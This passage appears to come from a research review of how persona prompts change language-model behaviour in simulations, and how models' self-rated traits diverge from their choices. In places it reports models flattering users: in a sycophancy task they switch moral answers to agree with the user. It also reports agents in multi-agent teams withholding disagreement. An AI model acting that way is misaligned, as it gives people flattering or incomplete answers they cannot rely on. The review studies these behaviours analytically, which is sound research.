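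The volunteers gave higher ratings for realism than the professionals did, with a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 3.5. The two groups also agreed slightly less than chance would predict on which conversations felt natural (Cohen's kappa was −.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That figure is very uncertain because there were only 12 conversations, but it is a reason to ask who judged a simulated client to be realistic.

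Neither study shows a model disobeying an instruction to hold back. Sim and colleagues designed their client to be "emotionally expressive", and Steenstra and colleagues varied traits such as the patient's confidence and self-awareness, but not willingness to talk. The studies are better evidence of what a model does when a prompt describes somebody in difficulty and the model has to infer that the person would be reticent. Its training to be helpful can then make the character forthcoming instead.

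### Clients told to resist

The patients in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* also ran on GPT-4o, but their prompts described their resistance explicitly. Experienced counsellors had helped write principles for how each patient should behave, and the researchers used only patients that other counsellors had rated highly. The 94 novice counsellors in the trial each met three of them, including a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children again.

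These patients did hold back, and between 88 and 92 of the 94 trainees rated each one's authenticity at least 5 out of 7, with averages from 6.1 to 6.3. One trainee described "almost like a stubbornness to them" and thought it good preparation for people without experience. So GPT-4o could play a reluctant client when given detailed directions. The comparison with SimPatient and the distressed client is only rough, though, because the scenarios differed and the trainees were novices, who may be easier to convince than professionals.

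The details of the resistance were less convincing. The trainee who complained that the patient refused every suggestion "in the nicest way possible" also argued that most real people would lie after the third or fourth suggestion and call it a good idea so that the counsellor would stop talking. On this view, a reticent client can seem agreeable while disclosing nothing, whereas the simulated patient kept engaging with each proposal in order to decline it.

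The patients doubted suggestions but reacted the same way to empathetic and unempathetic remarks, whereas a person who is slow to trust would normally notice whether the listener was kind. The trainees seem to have learned from these reactions. Among those who practised without feedback, the share of messages containing unhelpful suggestions fell by 5.9 percentage points, and the share showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 points. The last patient was also less forthcoming about emotions than the first, which may account for part of the drop in empathy.

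### Disengaged students and avoidant adults

Before *TutorUp* was built, 102 volunteer mathematics tutors in Mexico answered a survey about how disengaged pupils behave. Many of their descriptions were of things pupils fail to do: they do not attend, do not answer questions or messages, never ask questions, or know the answer but do not share it.

A chat model can directly play few forms of detachment, reticence or silence. *TutorUp* asked GPT-4o to play a disengaged student and make the tutor's job challenging, but also to keep replies brief and respond politely to greetings and questions. These instructions allow a student who says "I don't know, maybe 40?" in a bored way, but rule out one who ignores the tutor.

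The developers partly solved this by simulating three pupils at once. A separate agent reads the conversation and decides who speaks next, so one pupil can stay quiet while another answers. The agent, rather than the quiet pupil, makes this choice, but the effect on a tutor may be much the same.

In an early version, the prompt fixed each pupil's behaviour, and the pupils stayed disengaged whatever the tutor did. The developers had to rewrite the prompt to specify only the pupils' initial behaviour, which good teaching could then change. The uninvolved parent, by contrast, could not stop helping. The pupils had a definite part to play, however, and could act bored while still answering.

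Soares and colleagues simulated adults whose distance from others was supposed to come from their upbringing. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models of early 2024, answer the Adult Attachment Interview, a standard series of questions about childhood. Each model played 60 interviewees: 20 avoidant, 20 secure and 20 preoccupied, meaning very sensitive to separation and afraid of abandonment. Each interviewee had a life history and ten childhood memories, and the program supplied three relevant memories for every answer.

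The simulated answers carried some information about attachment. Soares and colleagues trained statistical classifiers on them. In a very small test of nine real people, four of them avoidant, these classifiers predicted attachment styles about as well as classifiers trained on human interviews. The researchers also represented every interview as a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The simulated interviews clustered by attachment style, but well away from the human ones. Shifting all the simulated points by the average difference between the two sets brought the sets closer together.

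This is not good evidence that the models acted avoidant. Before the analysis, the researchers removed pause marks and every answer of fewer than ten words from the human transcripts. Those decisions make sense for training a classifier, but pauses and short answers are among the most likely signs that someone is avoidant.

The simulated interviewees do not seem to have been curt. Claude 3 Opus produced about 500,000 tokens of output for 60 interviews of 19 questions, or roughly 440 tokens (330 words) per answer. This average covers all three attachment styles, so the avoidant adults may have said less than the others. They had also been given memories to draw on at every question, which gave them little reason to say "I don't remember".

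### Silence in groups of agents

Groups offer a better test of silence, because a conversation can continue without any one member. In their review of earlier work, Bai and colleagues state that silence in groups of language models requires a history of discussion and that "a persona alone does not produce it". They cite a simulation of film ratings, but its findings are narrower than their claim.

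*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models reproduce the spiral of silence. In this theory, which Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974, people who think they hold a minority view keep quiet for fear of isolation. The majority then looks larger than it is, which discourages the minority further.

In the study, 100 agents rated a film from 1 to 10, one after another. Some agents received a persona, some saw the average of the earlier ratings, some had both and some had neither. The films were too recent to be in the models' training data. The study used six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several small open models.

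To follow the majority, Zhong and colleagues counted ratings of 6 or more as positive. If pₖ is the positive share of the first k ratings, the size of the majority at that point is

Mₖ = max(pₖ, 1 − pₖ)

They then tested whether M rose as more agents voted, and whether the last 30 ratings clustered around one score.

GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-8B-Instruct, the two models reported most fully, gave almost uniformly positive ratings when they had neither a persona nor a history. With a history alone, the side that led at the start stayed ahead and the shares hardly changed. With personas alone, the ratings varied but showed no trend. Only personas and a history together produced the expected spiral, in which early disagreement gave way to a growing majority and closely clustered scores.

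But none of the agents could stay silent, because the prompt required "a single integer" even from an agent with an unpopular opinion. Zhong and colleagues use "silencing" to mean a decline in the share of minority ratings. The personas described people's occupations, interests and backgrounds, and the study did not test whether a reserved character would speak less than a talkative one. The prompt also labelled the earlier scores as the film's average rating, which an agent could reasonably treat as evidence about the film. The study supports the claim that personas alone did not make ratings converge, but it could not have detected a persona that made an agent keep quiet.

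Bai and colleagues' own simulation has a similar gap, which they acknowledge. They expected an autocratic chair to silence the deputy, but the program fixed the speaking order and gave the deputy a turn in every discussion. The deputy could soften or omit an objection but could not stay silent for the whole meeting.

Models do decline to speak when a system lets them. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated deciding to speak from writing the message. At a simulated town hall, its agents, which ran mostly on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, discussed a requirement to install solar panels. At each step, every agent privately assessed the discussion and decided whether to volunteer to speak. One available strategy was to "withhold". If no agent volunteered, the system picked one at random and made it speak in some runs, and allowed everyone to stay silent in others.

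Each agent rated, among other things, how much the discussion conflicted with its opinion and how risky it would be to speak up. The researchers combined these ratings into two indices, conflict and social pressure, each running from 0 to 1. When agents had to volunteer, a rise of 0.1 in the conflict index roughly doubled the odds of wanting to speak, while the same rise in the social pressure index roughly halved them. Both effects were stronger when speakers took turns in a fixed order.

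The choice of personas mattered too. One set included characters who were "disengaged" and "dismissive" about climate change, as well as alarmed and concerned ones. The odds that an agent in this set wanted to speak were about 0.3 times those in a set of matched supporters and opponents. The comparison is between whole sets, so it does not show that the disengaged character was the quiet one. The result may also be circular, because the same model produced both the ratings and the decision. Having just written that speaking was risky, it may have declined in order to be consistent. Even so, an uninvolved parent in such a system could leave a child's message unanswered, which Ye and Gao's parent could not.

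Designers of game-playing agents have adopted the same separation because talking too much can lose the game. In Werewolf, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) describes an agent that forms a private thought, scores its motivation to express it, and may then say nothing. By staying silent, a player with a secret role can avoid revealing it, or delay an accusation until another player has committed to a story.

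*Time to Talk* (2025) used a similar approach for Mafia, a closely related game. Its agent joined human players in a group chat and had to choose when to write. The most talkative players were the most likely to be voted out, which supported the decision to build an agent that avoids extremes. After the game, 59.6 per cent of the human players correctly identified the agent. The timing of its messages was presumably one reason the others did not, though what it wrote must also have mattered.

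Agents can also keep quiet about one thing while talking about everything else. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) examines teams of models that answer questions together, and uses their conversation logs to estimate how often agents withhold disagreement. In its mathematical model, discussion improves a team's answers less as this rate approaches a critical threshold, and not at all beyond it. The rate depends on the instructions, the model and the task. An agent that talks at length but never mentions its doubts would seem engaged if engagement were measured by counting words or turns.

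## Abstract dispositions versus words that name an action

Agents at the simulated town hall could keep quiet because "withhold" was on their list of strategies. Ye and Gao's uninvolved parent had no such list. Ye and Gao attributed its long replies to the abstractness of words like "detached", but they didn't test this explanation. Several experiments from 2026 come closer to testing it.

### The explanation and the objections to it

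According to the abstraction explanation, a disposition word does not specify an action, so the model writes whatever is likely in the setting. The disposition therefore affects only what the setting leaves open. For example, "detached" does not specify how a parent should answer a request for help with fractions, and in most writing an explanation follows such a request. Detachment can then affect only the rest of the reply, such as whether the parent asks about the child's day.

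Disposition words leave behaviour open, since many different acts can count as aloof, but they also rule a good deal out. Geng and colleagues found that a model's trait directions matched human ratings when prompts paired each trait with a fictional character known for it. The correlation was .78 with these prompts and still .64 with trait words alone, on the same 220 traits. A word like "cold" therefore pushes a model in a definite direction without any example, though it does not specify which cold act to choose. Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on this internal structure when it acts.

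Training, rather than the setting, may fill the gap left by an abstract description. Geng and colleagues added the fictional characters because trait words alone tended to suppress answers for negative traits. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, had five open models play 211 characters from profiles that averaged about 590 words and nearly 150 separate facts. It made little difference whether a profile was a list of fields or continuous prose. But in scenes with three characters, every model scored 6 to 9 points lower when most of the cast was immoral, and rewriting moral characters as immoral ones lowered two models' scores by about 20 points. A GPT-4o judge gave the scores and may have marked unpleasant behaviour down. Still, a lack of detail is unlikely to explain the models' difficulty with immoral characters, because the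 profiles were so detailed.

Models can sometimes enact a disposition without a favourable setting. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.2 to be "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying". The model sounded neurotic both in casual chat and in an electronics shop. Whether the prompt included those adjectives accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in the model's neuroticism ratings, and its role in the conversation accounted for 3 per cent.

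The abstraction explanation, unlike one based on training alone, predicts that a model given the same persona and the same options will behave differently when only the story around them changes.

### One investigation, three stories

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with three text-based games. Depending on the game, the agent is a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical research island, a support engineer with an urgent IT fault, or a detective looking into a diamond theft at a Victorian mansion.

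The choices are the same in every game. The agent works through four stages, from identifying the general type of problem to resolving it. At each turn it picks from a menu of documents to read, people to talk to, tests to run and places to move to. It can use each source only once per stage, and between stages the program clears the agent's memory of everything except its last answer.

The researchers wrote ten personas based on theories of learning style. For example, a "social collaborative" agent prefers to learn through conversation, while a "big-picture conceptual" one looks for overall patterns. The descriptions stayed the same in every game. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played seven scenarios of each of the three games three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions. All three models are well behind current ones.

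The agents behaved very differently in the three games. These are GPT-4o's average shares of each action, with moves making up the rest:

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| IT fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models showed the same pattern. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variance between sessions than the persona did. The only exception was how often Llama moved, where the persona explained slightly more.

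Wang and colleagues also trained a statistical classifier on 16 features of each session, such as the share of each action and the number of turns per stage. It identified the story at least 99.7 per cent of the time and the persona 25 to 41 per cent of the time. Guessing would identify the persona 10 per cent of the time. When they trained the classifier on one game and tested it on another, it identified the persona only 10.4 per cent of the time.

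They attribute the differences between games to the models' training text, where medicine is associated with consultation, IT with documentation and crime with forensic tests. Before building a fourth game, set in a professional kitchen, they predicted that it would involve more talking than the average of the first three. Talking made up 21 per cent of GPT-4o's actions in the kitchen game, compared with an average of 18 per cent in the first three. This is only a modest success, because the IT game lowers the average and the kitchen inspectors talked only slightly more than the detectives.

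The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose, so it should not be read as a general law. Their personas were mild; even the social collaborator accepts that technical details eventually require written sources. Each story also gave the agent an occupation, which is itself a kind of persona, since engineers, for example, read logs. Within a single game, the persona explained up to 64 per cent of the variance in some features, so the personas did affect the agents' behaviour, but often in different ways in different games.

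Some of the adjustment to the story may also have been sensible, because agents that read more in the IT game tended to succeed more (r = .32 to .35 in the three models). In the outbreak game, though, talking correlated with failure for GPT-4o (r = −.29) and with success for Llama (r = .18), so it did not consistently help.

### How the consistency index works

To find out which personas kept their character from game to game, Wang and colleagues built what they call the Behavioral Consistency Index. They first express each feature of a persona's behaviour relative to the other personas in the same game:

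z = (b − μ) / σ

Here b is the persona's average on that feature, μ is the average of all ten personas in the game and σ is their standard deviation. Subtracting μ removes the effect of the story, so a persona does not lose marks because every agent talks more in the outbreak game. The index is then the average correlation between the persona's profiles in the three possible pairs of games:

BCI = (r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃) / 3

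Suppose there were only three features: talking, reading and testing. A sociable persona scores (+1, −1, 0) in the outbreak game, (+2, −2, 0) in the IT game and (+1, 0, −1) in the theft game. The first two profiles correlate at 1, and each correlates with the third at .5, so the index is (1 + .5 + .5) / 3 = .67. If the persona had talked less and read more in the theft game, scoring (−1, +1, 0), the index would be (1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −.33.

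The first two profiles correlate perfectly even though one is twice as strong as the other. The index therefore measures the shape of a persona's behaviour and not its strength, so a barely noticeable persona can score highly.

Averaged over the three models, the social collaborator had the highest index, .44, and the big-picture thinker the lowest, −.13. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5 per cent of the resulting values were above .33. Many of the personas' scores are therefore hard to distinguish from chance. The scores also varied by model. The social collaborator scored .80 with Llama but .22 with GPT-4o.

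Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to behavioural anchors, which are features that a persona shifts by more than 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction in every game. Talking is an anchor for the sociable persona in the example, but reading is not, because its score in the theft game was 0. With Llama, the social collaborator had six anchors and the big-picture thinker had none. Across all 30 combinations of persona and model, the number of anchors explained 65 per cent of the variance in the index. Much of that follows from the definitions, since a persona that shifts many features the same way in every game will tend to have similar profiles across games. The result does not show that the wording of the description creates the anchors.

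### Taking the action words out

To test the effect of the wording, the researchers rewrote the social collaborator's description without the words "conversation" and "discussion". In the new version, the collaborator values "dialogic sense-making" and "intersubjective knowledge construction". GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version.

| Correlation between profiles | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
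| Outbreak and IT | −.23 | −.18 |
| Outbreak and theft | +.13 | −.02 |
| IT and theft | +.76 | +.22 |
| Index (average) | +.22 | +.01 |

The index fell by 95 per cent, but its original value of .22 was already below the .33 that shuffled labels exceed 5 per cent of the time, and most of the fall comes from one pair of games. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from −.38 to −.04, so the effect could be small.

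The amount of talking is easier to interpret. With the original description, the agent talked more than the average persona in all three games, by .31, .88 and .72 standard deviations. With the rewrite, it talked more by .12, .34 and .15. About two-thirds of the extra talking disappeared when the description no longer named talking directly. The remaining third suggests that GPT-4o could partly act on the abstract version, though the word "dialogic" in that version is close to "dialogue".

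The rewrite is also full of jargon, so GPT-4o may have talked less because the description didn't name talking or because it was obscure. Separating these explanations would take four versions. One would be plain and name the action ("likes to talk things over with people"), one would be plain without naming it ("values other people's views"), one would be obscure but name it ("evinces a marked predilection for conversation"), and one would be obscure without naming it. Wang and colleagues compared only the first and last kinds.

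Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a persona that likes to "examine each available resource once". Its index fell from .86 to .37 when they removed the concrete words, which is still fairly consistent. But in the main results the same persona had an index of about zero on GPT-4o, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The two tests make it plausible that concrete wording helps a persona carry over from one task to another, but they do not establish how much it helps or whether it would help a current model as much.

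### Why action words are not enough

Wang and colleagues tried to predict which personas transfer to a new game solely by counting the action words in their descriptions. The count correlated at .38 to .55 with how well the classifier recognised a persona in the new game, which was not statistically significant in any of the three models. The consistency index correlated more strongly, at .68 to .76, but it had the advantage of measuring the agents' actual behaviour.

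The failure of the word count is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only ten personas even a correlation of .55 can miss significance. The list of action words also includes "thorough", "systematic" and "practical", which don't name any action on the menu.

The quick and intuitive learner had the second-highest index, although its description has none of the listed action words. The description does contain "skims" and "move on", which imply brief visits and early decisions in any of the games. The hands-on persona prefers "doing and testing", and every menu includes testing, but its index ranged from .65 with Llama to −.21 with GPT-OSS-120B. The index seems to depend on whether a description implies behavior that is possible in every game and that the particular model responds to.

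Ordering the model to favour a particular action usually made that action more common, but the story still influenced how often the model took it. In 63 sessions with GPT-4o, the researchers replaced the personas with orders to devote at least 60 per cent of actions to reading, talking or testing. The required action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of order and game. Its share still varied between games by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 points without an order.

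The exception was the order to test in the theft game, which had no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the crime story had already raised testing as high as it could go. But without the order, testing made up only about 19 per cent of actions in that game. The agents may instead have run out of things to test, since they could use each source only once per stage.

The story's influence does not depend on the verbs in the menu. When the researchers replaced "read", "talk" and the other verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, talking in the outbreak game rose from 31 to 52 per cent of actions, and reading remained dominant in the IT game. Each game had only seven sessions, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

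Research on other tasks also favours descriptions of behaviour. Jun and colleagues cite earlier work in which behavioural guidelines produced better role-play than descriptive sketches. *C3AI* (2025) examined principles for AI constitutions, the written guidance some developers use to train models. In five sets of human preference data, principles about behaviour matched people's choices better than principles about traits. This finding concerns people's preferences, so it doesn't show what a model can act out.

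### Plain traits and explicit rules in a surgical team

Bai and colleagues compared rules with traits in a simulated spine surgery department. They described the traits in ordinary language, which avoids the problem of jargon. For example, the autocratic chair's self-esteem depends on being right, and an avoidant chair is "anxious by temperament". The trait versions could not contain words such as "operate", "test", "delay" or "family", so the model had to work out what such a person would do with a patient. The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone.

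| Chair and behaviour | No persona | Traits only | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: decides to operate now | 57% | 78% | 93% |
| Autocratic: leaves warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| Avoidant: decides to operate now | 57% | 15% | 2% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Avoidant: involves the family in the decision | 0% | 8% | 78% |

When the prompt described only traits, the autocratic chair kept 57 per cent of its effect on the decision to operate immediately, and the avoidant chair kept 76 per cent. Descriptions without action words can therefore substantially change consequential decisions. This is evidence against a strong version of the abstraction explanation, in which a disposition has little effect unless the prompt names what to do.

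Some behaviour, however, appeared only under the rules. The autocratic chair's trait description included an inclination to stop weighing evidence, but with traits alone it left no more warning signs unaddressed than a chair without a persona. The avoidant chair is meant to like spreading responsibility across as many people as possible, but it seldom involved the family unless the rules mentioned them.

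Bai and colleagues note that the missing behaviours would all break norms of good clinical practice, and suggest that alignment training may have suppressed them. Another possibility is that the traits appeared where the task offered a matching option. The chair had to choose one of five rulings. Operating now suits a hasty person and doing more tests first suits a fearful one, but none of the rulings handed the decision to the family. Repeating the experiment with less aligned models, as Bai and colleagues propose, would help to separate these explanations.

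Rules did not always work either. The avoidant chair had a rule to prefer the non-operative option, but it chose conservative care in only 3 per cent of runs. In 95 per cent it ordered more tests first, usually still intending to operate later.

### Role, style and the expression of traits

Nagao and colleagues measured how much the rest of a prompt affects how strongly an agent expresses a trait. Their GPT-5.2 agent talked for ten turns with another agent, either as a chat partner or as a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. Its prompt listed adjectives for one of the Big Five traits or omitted them. Some prompts also included an instruction to express itself as emotionally or as rationally as possible. They ran 20 conversations for each of the 54 combinations, for a total of 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how strongly the agent expressed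 each trait, and the results were broadly similar in the two languages.

The figures below are shares of the variance in ratings of the English dialogues. The rest comes from combinations of the three factors and from differences between conversations with the same prompt.

| Trait | Trait adjectives | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
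| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Openness fits the abstraction explanation best. A chat partner can be imaginative about almost anything, while a customer buying electronics has fewer chances to be. In the conversations without a style instruction, the role explained 42 per cent of the variance in openness and the adjectives 25 per cent. The salesperson role also made the personas more alike, except for the neurotic one.

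Concreteness explains the results for conscientiousness less well. "Rational" is no more concrete than "organized" or "reliable", yet the style instructions affected how conscientious the agent seemed far more than the adjectives for conscientiousness did. The agent can follow an instruction about how to speak in every turn, but it can show organisation or reliability only when it has something to organise or a promise to keep. The same reasoning may explain why neuroticism was so robust, since an agent can express worry in any sentence about any subject. Chat models are also usually calm and friendly, which leaves a lot of room to increase neuroticism but little to increase agreeableness.

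The ratings measure the impression the agent's words made on a judge, and decisions may be harder to influence. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) gave a small model with 8 billion parameters everyday situations in which a user asks for advice, and had it recommend one of several courses of action. A persona prompt for high neuroticism raised the share of neurotic recommendations only from 21.2 to 22.1 per cent, and one for high conscientiousness slightly lowered the share of conscientious recommendations, from 87.0 to 86.1 per cent. The extraversion prompt worked better, raising the share of extraverted recommendations from 45 to 57 per cent.

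When Zhang and colleagues instead strengthened a single feature of the model's internal activity, neurotic recommendations rose to 44 per cent. So the model could make such recommendations, even though the prompt had not produced them. The contrast with GPT-5.2 could reflect the difference between tone and decisions, or between a large model and a small one. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) examines a related gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

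### When variation between settings is humanlike

People also express their traits differently in different settings, so a persona that changes with the situation has not necessarily failed. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) use Whole Trait Theory to make this argument in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They describe a trait as a distribution of momentary states. A person's average is fairly stable, but their behaviour varies around it with their goals, feelings and company. An extravert may be sociable with friends and assertive in a negotiation.

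Han and colleagues gave agents high or low levels of each Big Five trait and put them in four kinds of conversation with a neutral agent: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to rescue from a burning museum, and a talk with somebody in distress. Differences between high and low levels, as rated by a judge model, were clearest in the small talk and the museum task. Agreeable agents reached agreement more often than disagreeable ones in both the refund dispute (20 per cent against 0) and the museum task (90 per cent against 70), though both kinds of agent agreed far more often in the museum task.

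Other traits had opposite effects in the two tasks. Highly neurotic agents agreed more often than calm ones in the museum task (90 against 30 per cent) but less often in the refund dispute (0 against 10 per cent). The opposite result would be just as easy to explain as this one, in which an anxious person might give in to a teammate but hold out for a refund. All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so the difference in the refund dispute may be a single conversation.

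The agents' vocabulary hardly adapted to the situation. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 for positive-emotion words in both small talk and the refund dispute, where one would expect a person to be less cheerful. Han and colleagues conclude that the variation they saw resembles human flexibility more than inconsistency, but they had no human conversations from the same tasks for comparison.

A large effect of setting is weak evidence that a persona has failed. Nearly everybody talks less in a library than at a party, and a sociable person can still be the most talkative one in both. A more worrying sign is a persona losing its position relative to others, which is how Buss and Craik judged consistency in people. Wang and colleagues' consistency index accounts for the setting's effect by subtracting each game's average, so its low values are better evidence of a problem than the finding that the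 story explained far more variance than the persona.

Even a low value can mislead if a trait takes different forms. Zhang and colleagues note that agreeableness may appear as reassurance in one situation and compromise in another. An index that looks for the same acts each time would miss that both express the same trait. This explanation is not very convincing for the social collaborator, because there was somebody to talk to in every game.

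A model's traits can also shift in a plausible direction but by the wrong amount. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tracks how models' measured traits change with locations and events, concludes that current systems are sensitive to context but do not regulate the intensity of traits well.

How much variation is acceptable also depends on the purpose. A company that wants a terse assistant probably wants it to be terse about everything. A researcher simulating a family needs parents whose behaviour depends on what the child says. For example, an uninvolved father might drive his daughter to hospital and still ignore her homework. But the situation does not justify how Mixtral played the uninvolved parent, because its permissive parent was hard to tell apart from the uninvolved one in much the same situation.

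## Describing a trait versus acting on it

Mixtral's uninvolved parent explained fractions to its child, but if given a questionnaire, it might well have agreed that it stays out of the child's life. Several research groups have looked for this kind of mismatch by giving a model a persona, asking it to rate its own traits, and putting it in a situation where the trait ought to affect a choice. The self-ratings usually follow the persona closely, but the choices follow it less closely. The size of the gap depends on the task, the questions, and whether the model can still see its earlier answers.

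### Two personas and two tasks

The best-known experiment of this kind is *The Personality Illusion*, from September 2025. It used 12 models tuned to follow instructions, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

The researchers first tested the models without personas. Each model rated itself from 1 to 5 on statements from two standard questionnaires, one for the Big Five and one for self-regulation, which is the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. It then did tasks that psychologists use to study risk-taking, conformity, honesty and bias. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance.

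The researchers then added personas, using only the two tasks with the most puzzling results. One persona was agreeable, with keywords such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and the other was self-regulated, with keywords such as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented". They wrote each persona in three prompt styles taken from earlier research, with three sets of keywords for each style.

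The task for the agreeable persona measures conformity. The model reads a moral dilemma and answers yes or no. It then gets the same dilemma with a message from a user who would choose the opposite answer and considers it more ethical. The sycophancy score is the share of dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's answer.

For the self-regulated persona, the researchers adapted the Columbia Card Task, which measures risk-taking. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards. Good cards add points, bad cards subtract them, and the first bad card ends the game. The model replies with the number of cards it would turn over. A higher number counts as riskier, and people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks.

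### Reading the regression

To find out what the personas had changed, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a set of scores came from a model with the persona rather than one with a default prompt. The coefficient, β, measures how much a score helps distinguish the two. When the score rises by one standard deviation, the odds that the persona was present are multiplied by e^β.

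| Persona | Score | β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The ranges cover the three prompt styles. A model's questionnaire answers almost always revealed the persona, while its choices revealed almost nothing about it.

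A persona can produce a large β without changing the score much, because even a small shift stands out when a model's default answers barely vary. We therefore cannot tell from the table how many points of agreeableness the persona added. The link between persona and sycophancy was statistically significant at the top of its range (p < .001), so at least one style of prompt seems to have made the models slightly more willing to give way.

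The self-reports also reflected traits other than the intended one. Conscientiousness scores identified the self-regulated persona even better than self-regulation scores did (β of 4.2 to 4.8), probably because keywords such as "disciplined" and "organized" describe conscientious people. Models given this persona also reported lower agreeableness and openness, although they had not been asked to.

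### Whether the tasks were fair

One objection is that broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too. This is somewhat relevant to the first part of the study, where the models had no persona, but less so to the second, where they were prompted to display the trait.

A better objection is that an agreeable person need not change their answer to a moral dilemma. They can hold to a moral view and express it gently, but these prompts allowed only "yes" or "no". Compassion might also have changed the first answer, for example by making the model less willing to sacrifice one person for several. The sycophancy score measures only switches, so it would not reflect that. The human research behind the expected link also includes studies of job candidates ingratiating themselves with interviewers, who have something to give them, whereas the user in the experiment has nothing to give the model.

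The card task has a different problem, which is that its prompt tells the model to maximise its points. Suppose that 31 of the cards add 10 points each and one subtracts 250. If n cards are still face down, turning another is worthwhile on average only while

10(n − 1) > 250

so the best plan is to stop after six cards. A disciplined player and a reckless one who both want the most points, and can both do the sum, should choose the same number. The persona can then show only if it overrides the instruction or spoils the arithmetic.

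The researchers point out that none of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A model that has to reply at once with a bare number cannot first review its persona and work out what such a person would do. Later results with reasoning models are mixed.

These objections make the study weak evidence that models cannot act agreeably. It supports much more strongly the claim that a questionnaire cannot establish whether they do, because the answers would have suggested success however the models behaved in the tasks.

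### Asking about the specific act

Several of the same researchers took up the first objection in a June 2026 follow-up. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on the four kinds of task and compared Big Five items with questions about the act itself. These questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they perceive, their sense of control and their intention.

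The correlations in this study compare runs of the same model, rather than different models. The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), with two versions of the questions for each task, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, for a total of 54 runs. The correlation shows whether a model that stated a stronger intention on one run than on another also behaved accordingly. Human studies compare different people, who vary far more than one model does between runs.

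When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was .25 over all four tasks. Without the implicit-bias task it was .40, which is within the range for human intentions. Big Five traits predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a significant correlation, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

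The researchers then repeated the procedure with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The last column below shows how well a model's behaviour matched across the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
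| Conformity | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The conformity result shows most clearly that the questions had been influencing the models' behaviour. Their stated intentions stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (r = .59), but their behaviour did not, and in the largest Qwen model it almost reversed, with a correlation of −.96. A model that has just endorsed a policy tends to follow it while the endorsement is still in the conversation, even without being told to be consistent. The comparison with people therefore somewhat favours the models, since people in intention studies do not usually act with the completed questionnaire in front of them.

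The implicit-bias task asked models to sort words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this reversal as agreement with theory. They had expected it because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. Their interpretation is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but in a test of whether models do what they say, the reversal should count as a failure.

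The correlations behind these averages also varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation was .75 within one conversation and .65 across two, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from .38 to .66. In the other nine models, the correlation across conversations was either negative or indistinguishable from zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −.53 even within one conversation.

### Personas and steadier self-reports

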